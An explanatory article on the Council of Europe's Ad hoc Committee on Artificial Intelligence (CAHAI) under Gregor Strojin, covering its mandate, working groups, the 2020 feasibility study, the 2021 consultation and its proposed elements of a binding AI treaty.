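# The Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) under Gregor Strojin, 2019–2021

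## The committee's mandate, chair and working groups

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was a committee of government experts at the Council of Europe, an international organisation in Strasbourg. From 2019 to 2021 its members examined whether artificial intelligence (AI) needed its own legal framework and what such a framework could contain. Gregor Strojin, a Slovenian lawyer, chaired it throughout. CAHAI had no mandate to write a treaty. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024.

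### The Council of Europe and its legal instruments

Ten European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not part of the European Union, though every EU member belongs to it. In CAHAI's time it had 47 members, including Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and Russia (whose membership ended in 2022). Unlike the EU, it cannot pass regulations that apply directly in every member state. It works mainly through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which the European Court of Human Rights applies.

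The Committee of Ministers makes the Council of Europe's decisions. It consists of the member states' foreign ministers, whose deputies in Strasbourg take their place at most meetings. Under the Council's Statute, the Committee may set up advisory and technical committees for particular purposes, and CAHAI was one of these.

The ministers can choose between two main kinds of text, conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it under international law. A recommendation is soft law, which advises governments without binding them, though the ministers can ask them to report on what they have done. Jörg Polakiewicz, the organisation's director of legal advice, told CAHAI in July 2020 that recommendations address only member states, while non-members can join conventions, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020). This was a reason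 to prefer a convention for anyone who wanted the United States or Japan in a common framework.

### The terms of reference

The mandate began in Helsinki on 17 May 2019, when the foreign ministers told their deputies to look into a legal framework for AI, according to a Council of Europe (2019) note to its human rights committee. The deputies approved CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September. (The Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 11 September 2019* (2019) says they expire at the end of 2019, but the terms themselves run to 31 December 2021.) Other parts of the organisation had already issued non-binding texts on AI, such as the ethical charter on AI in courts that the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice adopted in December 2018. The new question was whether to go beyond non-binding texts.

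In the central clause of the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), the ministers instruct CAHAI to "examine the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework covering how people design, develop and use AI. The members must consult widely outside government and build on the Council of Europe's own standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A second clause requires two products, a feasibility study and a set of potential elements. No clause mentions negotiating a treaty, and the phrase "legal framework" leaves open whether the result would be legally binding.

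The mandate also required CAHAI to take account of existing Council of Europe standards on digital technology, other international instruments and work under way in other organisations. It had to give weight to gender, social cohesion and the rights of people with disabilities, and to appoint a Gender Equality Rapporteur from among its members. A progress report was due by 31 May 2020. Members were to prefer environmentally sound methods, such as virtual meetings, whenever appropriate, and this clause soon proved useful. The committee's resources were modest: €80,000 a year for plenary meetings, €19,000 for the Bureau (the small steering group around the chair), €14,600 for working groups, and one and a half secretariat posts.

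Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, told the delegates at their first meeting how she read this mandate. In her speech, which ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller opens first meeting of CAHAI at the Council of Europe* reproduces, she argued that existing rights already covered much of the harm AI could do. She said the committee should make sure those rights held up, repair them where they failed, and then ask "Question Zero", her term for whether people want to use a given technology at all, even if it worked flawlessly.

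### Members, votes and observers

Each member state could send one or more representatives with expertise in digital governance and the law of AI, but had only one vote. Several groups could attend without a vote:

- other Council of Europe bodies, including the Parliamentary Assembly and the European Court of Human Rights
- the European Union and organisations such as the OECD, UNESCO and the OSCE
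- the observer states Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States, which Israel joined in 2020
- internet companies in partnership with the Council of Europe
- civil society organisations, universities and other private bodies that CAHAI admitted

The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2011), which governed CAHAI throughout its existence, allowed ad hoc committees to vote only on procedure. On matters of substance, they had to make a unanimous recommendation or, if that proved impossible, a majority recommendation that included the dissenting opinions. A few governments therefore could not block a text, but they could have their objections recorded in it, which gave the others a reason to look for wording that everyone could accept. Observers could also propose wording, but it could be put to a vote only if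 a member sponsored it.

The committee could admit observers only by unanimous decision. If members disagreed, a two-thirds majority could refer the application to the Committee of Ministers. At the July 2020 plenary, Strojin welcomed 12 new observers from civil society, academia and the private sector. Three other applicants, the free-expression group Article 19, the European Broadcasting Union and Women at the Table, presented their cases at the same meeting but did not win two-thirds support. The Council of Europe recorded the outcome without giving reasons. Observers who had already been admitted had real access to the committee's work. For example, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis sat in the plenary and two of the working groups for more than 18 months.

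### Plenaries and working groups

The full committee met six times and delegated most of the preparation to three working groups. The dates below come from the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page and the meeting reports.

| Body | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Plenary | 18–20 November 2019; 6–8 July 2020; 15–17 December 2020; 26 February 2021; 5–7 July 2021; 30 November–2 December 2021 |
| Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG) | 21–22 September 2020; 15–16 October 2020; 21–22 January 2021; 18–19 March 2021; 27 May 2021; 11–12 October 2021 |
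| Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG) | 5–6 October 2020; 5–6 November 2020; 22–23 June 2021 |
| Legal Frameworks Group (CAHAI-LFG) | 10–11 February 2021; 8–9 April 2021; 31 May–1 June 2021; 20–21 September 2021; 2–3 November 2021 |

The first plenary took place in Strasbourg. The delegates planned the second for March 2020, but because of the pandemic they met by video in July instead. The third and the last plenaries were also online. More than 200 people joined the December 2020 session, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). The one-day meeting in February 2021 dealt with the public consultation, and the final plenary adopted the paper on possible elements.

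The Policy Development Group, co-chaired by Wolfgang Teves of the German justice ministry and Zoltán Turbék of the Hungarian foreign ministry, prepared the feasibility study. States could appoint up to 20 experts, and interested observers could also take part. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG)* (2020), the group's tasks included identifying high-risk and high-opportunity uses of AI and preparing "proposals for a specific legal instrument regulating artificial intelligence". This wording went further than the ministers' terms and came close to assuming that such an instrument was feasible. After finishing the study, the group took on the narrower tasks of developing a method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and preparing guidance on AI in the public sector.

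The Consultations and Outreach Group, chaired by Andrey Neznamov of Russia and Victoria Alsina, was the most constrained of the working groups. It had to work out whom to consult and how. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG)* (2020) set deadlines between September and December 2020 for a map of stakeholders, templates for national consultations, a calendar and a first consultation document. By November the group's members had found about 40 possible consultation tools, and the secretariat advised them to cut the list to a small set. The co-chairs asked for an extra meeting, but the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020) explains that the secretariat had neither the money nor the staff for one and that the ministers had fixed the deadlines. The co-chairs of the Policy Development Group eventually drafted the questionnaire for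 the 2021 consultation.

The Legal Frameworks Group started in February 2021, after the study was complete, to select the elements of a possible legal instrument. Three people stood for the chair, and the members elected two of them: Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven and vice-chair of CAHAI, and Riccardo Villa of the Italian foreign ministry. Experts from 22 states took part, many of them from ministries of justice or foreign affairs. They split into seven sub-groups, whose subjects ranged from scope and basic principles to "red lines", meaning uses of AI that carry an unacceptable risk.

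This group had to be careful about how close it came to writing law. On the day of its first meeting, Homo Digitalis described the group's mandate as including "concrete text proposals in the form of possible legal instrument(s)". The secretariat then wrote a confidential set of model provisions at the group's request. These let the experts see how the elements might look as articles, but Valcke and Villa (2021), in *Progress Report*, insisted that the provisions were not a basis for treaty negotiations and would not go to the plenary. The plenary would instead get a document that described the elements and their legal context without using treaty language. This kept the group within its mandate but left the drafting, and many of the arguments that come with it, to whoever came next.

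This group and the Policy Development Group worked towards a joint product, the potential elements. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021), the legal group took the study's chapter on rights and obligations, and the policy group took mainly the chapters on risks and follow-up mechanisms.

### From a draft to the ministers

The feasibility study is the clearest example of how a text moved through the committee. Members of the Policy Development Group commented on a draft in the autumn of 2020, and a revised version went to the December plenary, where delegates discussed its ten chapters in turn. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), the Netherlands, Russia, Sweden and Israel wanted a conclusion that did not promote one type of instrument over another. Strojin and the Policy Development Group's chair replied that the study was a policy document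 and not a draft legal framework. The delegates worked their amendments into a consolidated text and adopted it unanimously on 17 December. It then went to the Committee of Ministers.

The deputies' Rapporteur Group on Legal Co-operation examines files like CAHAI's before the Committee of Ministers does. This stage could be slow. The delegations approved CAHAI's progress report in writing, and Strojin presented it to the rapporteurs on 7 July 2020, but they postponed their examination until September. The Committee of Ministers approved the report on 23 September.

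The Committee of Ministers alone would decide what to do with any text, including whether it became a binding treaty or soft law. The experts in the Legal Frameworks Group therefore agreed at their first meeting to draft provisions that would suit a treaty but could be adapted to soft law, according to the Council of Europe's *Liste des décisions et rapport abrégé* (2021).

### Strojin and the powers of the chair

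Strojin came to the post from the courts. According to the OECD's short biography, *Gregor Strojin*, he has a master's degree in international and comparative law, specialised in information technology and intellectual property, and worked at the Supreme Court of Slovenia from 2002. In 2018 he became State Secretary at the Ministry of Justice, the rank just below minister. CAHAI's attendance lists from early 2021 give his position as adviser to the president of the Supreme Court.

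The delegates elected Strojin chair on 18 November 2019, the first day of the first plenary, for a one-year term, renewable once. The Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019) also lists Valcke as vice-chair and five further members of the Bureau, from Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland. The Bureau helped the chair between meetings but could not decide anything of substance on the committee's behalf.

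Strojin's formal powers as chair were procedural. The Secretary General drew up the agenda in close consultation with him. He led the discussion, summed up its conclusions and could call to order a speaker who strayed from the subject or the terms of reference. A chair normally keeps a member's vote, but loses it if the same country has appointed a second expert. The 2020 reports record Slovenia's statements separately from Strojin's, so Slovenia had probably appointed a second expert, leaving him without a vote.

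In July 2020, Russia proposed a larger Bureau. Strojin pointed out that only the Committee of Ministers could change its size, and opened the floor for views. Germany, Spain, Armenia and Azerbaijan supported the idea, while Andorra and the Czech Republic spoke against it. Later that year, the ministers' deputies raised the number of seats from seven to nine, and the additional seats went to Romania and the United Kingdom.

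As chair, Strojin could propose which group should take up an unresolved question, and he often did. In July 2020 delegates disagreed about how to enforce a future framework. He concluded that the report would note the variety of opinions and that the Policy Development Group should look for a consensus. In December delegates could not settle on a definition of AI. Strojin suggested keeping the study's wording and passing the question to the Legal Frameworks Group. By the following June, that group's members had agreed that a future instrument needed a clear, general definition, possibly based on the OECD's.

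## The feasibility study of December 2020

In its 179-paragraph feasibility study, CAHAI set out how AI could harm human rights, democracy and the rule of law, looked for gaps in existing legal protection, and compared the legal texts that could fill them. The committee leaned towards a binding treaty but did not decide how detailed it should be.

### A broad notion of AI

CAHAI had no agreed definition of AI to start from. According to the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), scientists had not settled on one, and the international organisations that had worked on AI each described it differently. If lawmakers name particular techniques, the definition soon goes out of date, but if they keep it vague, countries may apply the treaty to different things.

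The members agreed on a technology-neutral approach. A future framework would cover any AI system that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether it learned from data or followed rules written by a programmer. It would extend to automated decision-making in general. The approach had a precedent in the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, the Oviedo Convention, which does not define its subject either.

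The feasibility study also treated AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that their effects depend on the data, the purpose and the people in charge as well as on the software. The same face-recognition technique can unlock a phone or pick a protester out of a crowd. Most of the recommendations therefore concern uses of AI rather than techniques.

### Scale, opacity and feedback loops

Human officials make mistakes and discriminate too, so CAHAI's members had to explain why AI deserved separate treatment. They pointed to three features.

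The most obvious concern is scale. Suppose a welfare agency runs 5 million claims through a system with an error rate of 0.1%. The agency wrongs 5,000 people. An official with an error rate of 1% who decides 2,000 claims a year wrongs only 20, but the agency would need 2,500 such officials to decide all the claims, and together they would wrong 50,000. The members accepted that AI can reduce human error and bias, but they worried that one flaw can affect a whole population and harm the same group every time. In what lawyers call proxy discrimination, for example, a system may treat people differently according to their postcode, which can stand in for their ethnicity.

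Such flaws are hard to find because many machine-learning systems are opaque, and even their developers struggle to trace how they arrived at a result. Several companies and public bodies may have worked on a system at different stages, so a person harmed by it may not know whom to hold responsible.

Feedback loops can make a flaw worse. If software sends fraud inspectors mainly to one district, they will find most of their cases there. Retraining the software on those cases will then strengthen the original bias.

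### The rights at stake

The members linked these risks to particular articles of the ECHR. Article 5 protects liberty, and Article 6 protects the right to a fair trial. Some systems that predict reoffending base their scores on traits that a defendant shares with other people, such as address, income or debts, so a judge who trusts the score may be sentencing a person for what others with those traits have done. If nobody can explain the score, the defence cannot challenge it on equal terms.

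Under Article 8, which protects private life, the members were most concerned about systems that track faces, gait, voice or heart rate. They added that no sound scientific evidence shows that such data reveal a person's emotions. Facial recognition at a demonstration also affects freedom of expression and assembly under Articles 10 and 11, because people may stay at home if they lose the anonymity of the crowd.

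Much of this analysis came from Muller (2020), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*. CAHAI had formally engaged her organisation to advise it, according to ALLAI's *The Impact of AI on Human Rights*. Some passages of the study follow her report almost word for word, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. There was also little case law. Muller cited Dutch, French and British rulings on AI and Article 8, and the Dutch and French courts had found violations. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case about AI, and CAHAI knew of none pending there.

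### What rules already existed

Before proposing new law, CAHAI had to show that existing rules were not enough. It commissioned a review of ethics guidelines, the form that most AI rules took at the time. The review, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), covered 116 documents from governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 101 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 97. Only 62 explicitly called for respect for human rights.

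Those who agreed on a word often disagreed about how to put it into practice. It was unclear, for example, whether transparency meant that developers should publish their source code, open their data or do something else. Companies tended to look for technical ways of explaining a system's output, while government bodies put more weight on audits. Some aims also conflicted. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, for instance, but this is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

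Ienca and Vayena concluded that soft law could not replace binding rules, partly because companies might promote self-regulation to avoid them. CAHAI agreed. The review is good evidence that the guidelines conflicted, but weaker evidence that they failed, because it covered what organisations wrote and not how they behaved. Ienca and Vayena also left out guidelines by intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD, and acknowledged that their search may have favoured English texts.

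Alessandro Mantelero of the University of Turin reviewed for CAHAI the binding legal instruments on data protection, health, democracy and justice. The committee's members accepted the conclusion that these instruments did not always provide adequate safeguards.

CAHAI also surveyed its members and observers, with replies up to 30 September 2020. Thirty member states and four observer states had AI strategies or policies, but only four member states had laws on specific AI systems, including rules for testing self-driving cars. Two more were drafting laws, on recruitment and on automated decisions by public authorities. The small number of AI-specific laws does not by itself prove a legal gap, since general laws on discrimination or data protection also apply to AI.

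### The gaps in existing law

CAHAI's central finding takes account of this point. The members wrote that there was "no legal vacuum" but that existing law left several gaps.

Many rights are too general to guide people who build or use AI. The right to a fair trial, for instance, does not state that a defendant may inspect and challenge evidence that an AI system produced, and judges may disagree about whether to infer this. Non-discrimination law has a related problem, because an AI system can sort people by traits that the law does not protect. The members gave the example of an online shop that charges users of a certain web browser more because they seem willing to pay more.

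Existing law also did not explicitly and comprehensively guarantee human oversight, technical robustness or explainability. Without an explanation, a person who suspects discrimination may be unable to prove it, so the lack of guaranteed explainability also weakens other rights.

Another gap concerned harm to society as a whole. A person can sue over a breach of their own rights, but a disinformation campaign may damage an election without giving any one voter a strong case. The members thought that public authorities would have to oversee such risks. Finally, differences between national rules made it harder to deal with harm across borders and to sell AI products abroad, and were a particular problem for small countries that depend on their neighbours' regulation.

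### How a token review can defeat a right

The gap in human oversight is easiest to see in Convention 108+, the 2018 update of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if the decision is "based solely on an automated processing of data" and nobody has considered their views.

Suppose a welfare agency's software recommends ending a man's benefits, and an official has to confirm this. The official has one minute for each case, cannot see the reasons for the recommendation and almost always accepts it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes this more likely. In effect, the software has made the decision. But because an official confirmed it, the agency can say it was not "solely" automated, and the man loses the protection. To get it back, he would have to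 prove that the official had not meaningfully reviewed his case, probably without knowing how the agency works.

The right also covers only personal data, and a national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The 2018 changes had not yet entered into force when CAHAI adopted the study. The members also noted that neither Convention 108+ nor the EU's data protection regulation contained an explicit right to an explanation. This slightly overstates the gap, since Convention 108+ lets people learn the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them.

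CAHAI responded by specifying what a real review requires. The reviewer must have the power to override the system and enough time to do so, and where feasible should not know beforehand what the system decided. CAHAI kept the word "solely" in its own version of the right, which therefore covers only fully automated decisions. It compensated by adding a separate right to contest any decision that an AI system made or informed, and to have a person review it.

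### Nine principles

That right belongs to a longer catalogue. The members set out nine principles for a future legal framework and attached rights for individuals and obligations for states to each of them:

- human dignity
- preventing harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- personal freedom and autonomy
- non-discrimination, fairness, diversity and gender equality
- transparency and explainability
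- privacy and data protection
- accountability and responsibility
- democracy
- the rule of law

The feasibility study drew on the themes that Ienca and Vayena had found in ethics guidelines, but its list of principles differs from theirs. Dignity appeared in only 20 of the 116 guidelines. Democracy and the rule of law were not among the recurring themes, and CAHAI added them because they are purposes of the Council of Europe.

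CAHAI derived rights and duties from principles such as transparency. If a bank uses AI to refuse a loan, the customer cannot challenge the refusal without knowing that AI played a part and how it worked. CAHAI therefore proposed a right to prompt notice that an AI system had made or informed a significant decision. It also proposed a right to a meaningful explanation of how the system works, what it optimises for, what kind of data it uses and how it affects the person's interests.

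Treaties of this kind bind states, not companies, so the matching obligations fall on governments. States would have to make developers document their data and algorithms well enough for a later audit. They would also have to publish information about the AI systems in their own public services. The members acknowledged that a full explanation is not always possible and that making a system easier to explain can make it less accurate. In such cases they wanted independent auditors to be able to check the system instead. They also allowed for trade secrets, intellectual property and national security, without settling how much weight to give them.

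### Risk, precaution and red lines

CAHAI recommended a risk-based approach, in which the rules for each use of AI depend on how likely it is to cause harm and how serious, widespread and reversible that harm would be. A use that poses no risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law would face no extra rules. The members also wanted regulators to consider whether not using AI would be riskier than using it.

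This works less well when nobody knows how bad the harm could be. For uses where the risk is high and it is very uncertain whether the harm is reversible, the members recommended a precautionary approach, under which states could act before the evidence was complete. The strictest measures would be red lines, meaning a ban or moratorium. The candidates they named were remote biometric recognition that could lead to mass surveillance or social scoring, and covert AI-driven manipulation of individuals. They wanted states to agree on red lines internationally, so that no country would fear losing business by acting alone.

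Muller had proposed a longer list, which also included deep fakes and interfaces between humans and AI. But neither she nor CAHAI asked for absolute bans in every case. The study allows exceptional use of such technologies if a law provides for it, the use is necessary and proportionate, and it takes place under controlled conditions. Elsewhere, the members wrote that AI-driven mass surveillance was incompatible with the Council of Europe's standards, but they suggested restrictions first and a ban only "where essential".

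### Liability and compliance

The members were more hesitant about who should pay for damage. Some thought existing liability law was enough, while others wanted special rules for AI. One clear problem was that the Council of Europe's product liability convention, which had never entered into force, covered movable products but not stand-alone software. CAHAI left it to the ministers to decide whether a future framework should deal with liability. If it did, people harmed by AI should have the same protection as people harmed by older technologies. The rules would also have to cover cases where the developer, the company using the system and the victim are in three different countries.

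To check compliance, CAHAI suggested five tools:

- human rights due diligence, including impact assessments
- certification and quality labels
- independent audits
- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision
- automated monitoring of systems in use

States would decide which checks on AI systems to make compulsory. CAHAI wanted systems checked before they went into use and at intervals afterwards, because a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it passed its first test. It also warned that companies should not be able to use a certificate to avoid liability. At the international level, a committee of the treaty's parties or an observatory could monitor how states carried out their commitments, but CAHAI thought it too early to choose.

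### The possible legal forms

The ministers could add new rights to the ECHR through an additional protocol. This would be the strongest commitment, and people would not have to wait for the European Court of Human Rights to derive new rights from existing ones. But a protocol is poorly suited to detailed duties such as record-keeping. Some states might never ratify it, and it would bring technical disputes to a court that already had too many cases.

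Amending existing treaties would make use of institutions already in place. Convention 108+, for example, relies on national data protection authorities that could take on AI as well. But it protects individuals only in connection with their personal data, so states would have to amend other treaties too in order to deal with damage to elections or courts. They had also revised it just two years earlier. The members considered combining amendments with a protocol to the ECHR, but this would be slow, and AI was spreading quickly.

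A new convention could set concrete rights and duties across all sectors. Common rules would build trust in AI products from abroad. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, with 64 parties, showed that such a treaty could attract countries outside the organisation. In October 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had recommended a binding instrument, possibly a convention. However, no state has to ratify a convention, even if it voted for the text.

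A framework convention is equally binding in international law but less specific. It sets out principles and general duties, and each state decides how to implement them. This makes agreement easier, and states can add detailed protocols later. Muller had suggested this form as a first step, to restate existing rights in the context of AI. However, individuals generally cannot invoke such principles until their own country has passed legislation. The later protocols would also need ratification and could make the system harder to follow.

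Soft law is quick to adopt and easy to revise, but nobody can enforce it, and the ECHR already obliges states to protect people's rights effectively. CAHAI therefore considered soft law useful as a supplement but insufficient on its own.

### Why CAHAI left the type of treaty open

The members favoured a binding horizontal instrument, a treaty setting common principles for all sectors, combined with further binding or non-binding instruments for particular fields. The general treaty was necessary because companies can adapt an AI system built for one sector to another. But a system that identifies faces in public raises different problems from one that recommends songs, so sectoral texts were necessary too. States could also revise those texts with less formality as the technology changed.

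The main objection was that a convention with detailed obligations might be premature. Governments could refuse to join a treaty they found too rigid. If they did join, strict rules could hold back research, including work that might save lives. CAHAI replied that binding rules would also give states and companies legal certainty, and that the drafters could avoid excessive detail. Alternatively, the drafters could choose a framework convention and leave the details for later.

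This reply addresses the danger of rigidity but conflicts with the study's diagnosis. CAHAI had just found that existing rights were too general to guide developers and judges. A treaty of broad principles would leave much of that problem unsolved until national parliaments filled in the details. They might do so in different ways, which would bring back the fragmentation that CAHAI wanted to reduce. The members asked for "more granular provisions" in a text that was not "overly prescriptive", but did not say how detailed the provisions should be.

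The vague wording also suited the four delegations that had not wanted the study to favour one type of instrument. The members wrote only that an appropriate framework would "likely" contain both binding and non-binding parts, and they referred to "a convention or framework convention" without choosing between them. They invited the Committee of Ministers to let CAHAI work out the specific elements, which "could include a binding legal instrument". Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument* presents the result more firmly, as a proposal for a framework with both kinds of parts.

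## The 2021 consultation and the possible elements of a legal framework

CAHAI's mandate required it to work on the basis of broad consultation, but the members adopted the feasibility study before consulting the public and could only announce in its sixth chapter that a consultation would follow. This order was deliberate, as the Council of Europe explained in a document on the Consultations and Outreach Group, because the study's findings would give outsiders a first text to discuss. The drawback was that outsiders could influence the content of a legal framework but not the finding that one was needed.

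### The questionnaire and the respondents

The consultation opened on 30 March 2021. According to the Council of Europe's web page *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*, only representatives of institutions could reply. The page linked to the feasibility study and to a primer by the Alan Turing Institute. The primer, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), took much of its content from the study, so respondents who read both found largely the same analysis in each.

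The questionnaire had 49 questions, not counting those about the respondents. In 22 of them, respondents rated their agreement with a statement or the usefulness of a measure. In others they picked a few items from a list, and 11 were open questions with a limit on the length of the answer. The plenary had approved the text in February. One delegation objected to the wording of question 40, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021). In the published version, this question asks whether facial recognition in public spaces should be prohibited.

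By 9 May, the secretariat had received 260 replies. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) reports that 31% of respondents came from civil society, 28% from government, 20% from universities and 19% from business. All but 26 were from Europe. The secretariat wrote the analysis with support from a scientific expert, Professor Marc-Antoine Dilhac. The European Commission sent a letter about its proposal for an AI law, which it had published on 21 April while the consultation was open.

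### Definition, red lines and binding rules

Almost half of the respondents (48.5%) wanted a simple, technology-neutral definition of AI. Another 16.5% wanted no definition, 13.5% wanted one focused on automated decision-making, and 4.6% preferred one focused on machine learning.

A disagreement between two digital rights organisations shows why this was difficult. The British group Global Partners Digital argued in its reply, *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), that the neutral definition was too vague and that countries would apply it differently. It preferred "automated decision-making", which it considered broad but reasonably clear. CDT Europe, the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought that this term was too narrow. It gave the example of software that extracts information from job applicants' CVs without ranking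 the applicants. Such software doesn't make the decision, but it can mislead the person who does by leaving out a qualification.

On risk, respondents most often chose justice (140 replies) and law enforcement (132) as the areas where AI was most likely to violate rights. The applications that worried them most were the scoring of individuals (166) and facial recognition by the police (164). When asked about systems already proven to violate human rights, 55% supported a ban and only 6% opposed one, but 34% chose "other" and few of them explained why. For systems that merely posed a risk, most respondents preferred regulation to prohibition:

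| Type of risk | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | 28.8% | 10.8% | 51.9% | 5.4% |
| High impact, low probability | 6.9% | 13.5% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
| Low impact, high probability | 4.2% | 4.6% | 57.7% | 28.5% |

Facial recognition in public spaces was the most divisive subject. Of the respondents, 53% supported a ban, 25% opposed it, and the rest had no clear opinion. The Consultations and Outreach Group nevertheless recorded no clear majority either way, according to the Council of Europe's report of the group's June meeting. A much larger share of respondents, 82%, wanted a person to check any facial recognition result before anyone used it to restrict someone's freedom.

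The secretariat concluded that 74% of respondents supported a legally binding instrument. However, respondents were not asked this directly. The figure matches the share who disagreed that existing instruments were sufficient, and someone could hold that view and still prefer a new recommendation to a treaty. Other answers support the conclusion better. For example, 85% thought that self-regulation by companies was not enough, and 79% wanted impact assessments to be part of a binding instrument.

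### What a self-selected sample can show

The respondents were organisations that had heard of the consultation and had the time to reply. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) published a guide with model answers for them, but nobody knows how many used the answers. One of ECNL's lawyers also sat in CAHAI's working groups, representing non-governmental organisations. In *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), ECNL linked civil society groups' large share of the replies to their efforts to publicise the survey.

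This matters most where the result was close, as it was on the facial recognition ban, which 137 of about 260 respondents supported. About 80 replies came from civil society, but the secretariat did not break down the vote by type of respondent. If, say, 64 of the 80 civil society groups supported the ban, only 73 of the other 180 respondents did, or 41%. A different mix of respondents could then have turned the majority into a minority.

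The mix of respondents is less likely to explain the larger majorities. For instance, 243 of the 260 respondents agreed that a human judge should review any decision an AI system takes in court proceedings. Even if the other 17 all came from business, about two-thirds of the 50 or so business respondents must have agreed. This is good evidence of agreement across the sectors that replied, but not of what the public thought or what governments would sign.

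Respondents also criticised the format. Global Partners Digital's *GPD responds to Council Of Europe consultation on a legal framework* (2021) objected that many of the most important questions left no room for explanation, and that the organisers had done little to reach people outside Europe, even though non-European states would probably be able to join a treaty. In response to similar complaints, the secretariat said that limited options force respondents to set priorities. But the written comments were often more useful than the percentages to people drafting a law. Some respondents, for example, wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that their systems did not discriminate.

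The results did not bind CAHAI. The secretariat passed them to the Legal Frameworks Group, which was choosing the elements of a future treaty.

### A binding treaty for public and private actors

CAHAI adopted its paper on these elements on 2 December 2021, the last day of its final plenary (Council of Europe, *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting*, 2021). *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), the version sent to the ministers, recommends a "legally binding transversal instrument", the kind of cross-sector treaty that the study had favoured. Further texts, binding or not, could again cover particular fields. In June 2021, Strojin had told the Consultations and Outreach Group that the foreign ministers reaffirmed the aim of a binding transversal instrument at their session on 21 May.

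The treaty would cover the design, development and use of AI by public authorities and private companies. Basic requirements such as transparency would apply to every system, because without them nobody could tell how risky a system was. Stricter requirements would depend on the risk. CAHAI wanted the drafters to make it easy for states outside Europe that shared the Council of Europe's standards to join. Besides the cybercrime convention, it cited the organisation's data protection convention, which had 55 parties, as an example.

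CAHAI excluded national defence from the treaty's scope because the Council of Europe's Statute places it outside the organisation's competence. It left later discussions to settle whether the treaty should cover national security or "dual use" systems, which have both military and civilian purposes. A drone's image-recognition software, for example, might find targets for an army and missing hikers for a rescue service.

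### Risk classes and the conditions for a ban

States would use concrete and objective criteria to sort AI systems into categories such as low, high and unacceptable risk. The treaty should allow for a full or partial ban or moratorium where the risk is unacceptable, which could extend to research and development. CAHAI drew attention to two candidates. One was using biometric data to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, especially if this led to mass surveillance. The other was social scoring that determines access to essential services.

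Before banning an AI system, a state would have to identify an unacceptable risk on an objective basis and, after careful examination, find that no other feasible measure could reduce the risk equally well. A review procedure would also have to allow the ban to end if the risk fell or a suitable safeguard became available. For example, a state that banned an emotion-recognition system because it misread people from some cultures might have to lift the ban if the developer corrected this, unless the state had also relied on another objection, such as the invasion of privacy.

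### Notice, review and supervision

People would have a right to know that an AI system was involved in a decision that affected their legal rights or other significant interests, and a right to an effective remedy before a national authority. They could also choose to deal with a human in addition to or instead of the system. States could make exceptions by law where these were necessary and proportionate.

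In the public sector, people would have a right to human review of decisions that an AI system took or informed, unless "competing legitimate overriding grounds" excluded it. Companies acting for public authorities would have to meet the same standards. The treaty should also protect whistle-blowers who report systems that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Each state would have to ensure compliance, and CAHAI suggested that the drafters consider national supervisory authorities with enough staff, expertise and independence. A committee of the treaty's parties would support its implementation internationally. On elections, the members wanted the treaty to address the use of AI to shape public opinion, but they thought separate texts could deal with deep fakes and targeted political advertising.

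### HUDERIA

To find out which systems needed the stricter rules, CAHAI proposed a Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment, or HUDERIA. Every system would go through a short initial review. A full assessment would normally be compulsory only if the review found clear and objective signs of risk. It would have at least four steps:

1. **Risk identification:** find out which rights, democratic processes or legal principles the system could affect.
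2. **Impact assessment:** estimate how likely and how severe the effects would be.
3. **Governance assessment:** establish who is responsible for reducing the harm, and what role the people affected have.
4. **Mitigation and evaluation:** choose safeguards and keep checking whether they work.

Assessors would repeat the assessment if the system changed substantially or someone used it for a new purpose. The more severe the possible harm, the more they would have to involve outsiders, including people the system could affect. The assessment would not weigh benefits against harms. Whether a legitimate aim justified interfering with rights would be considered separately, at a later stage.

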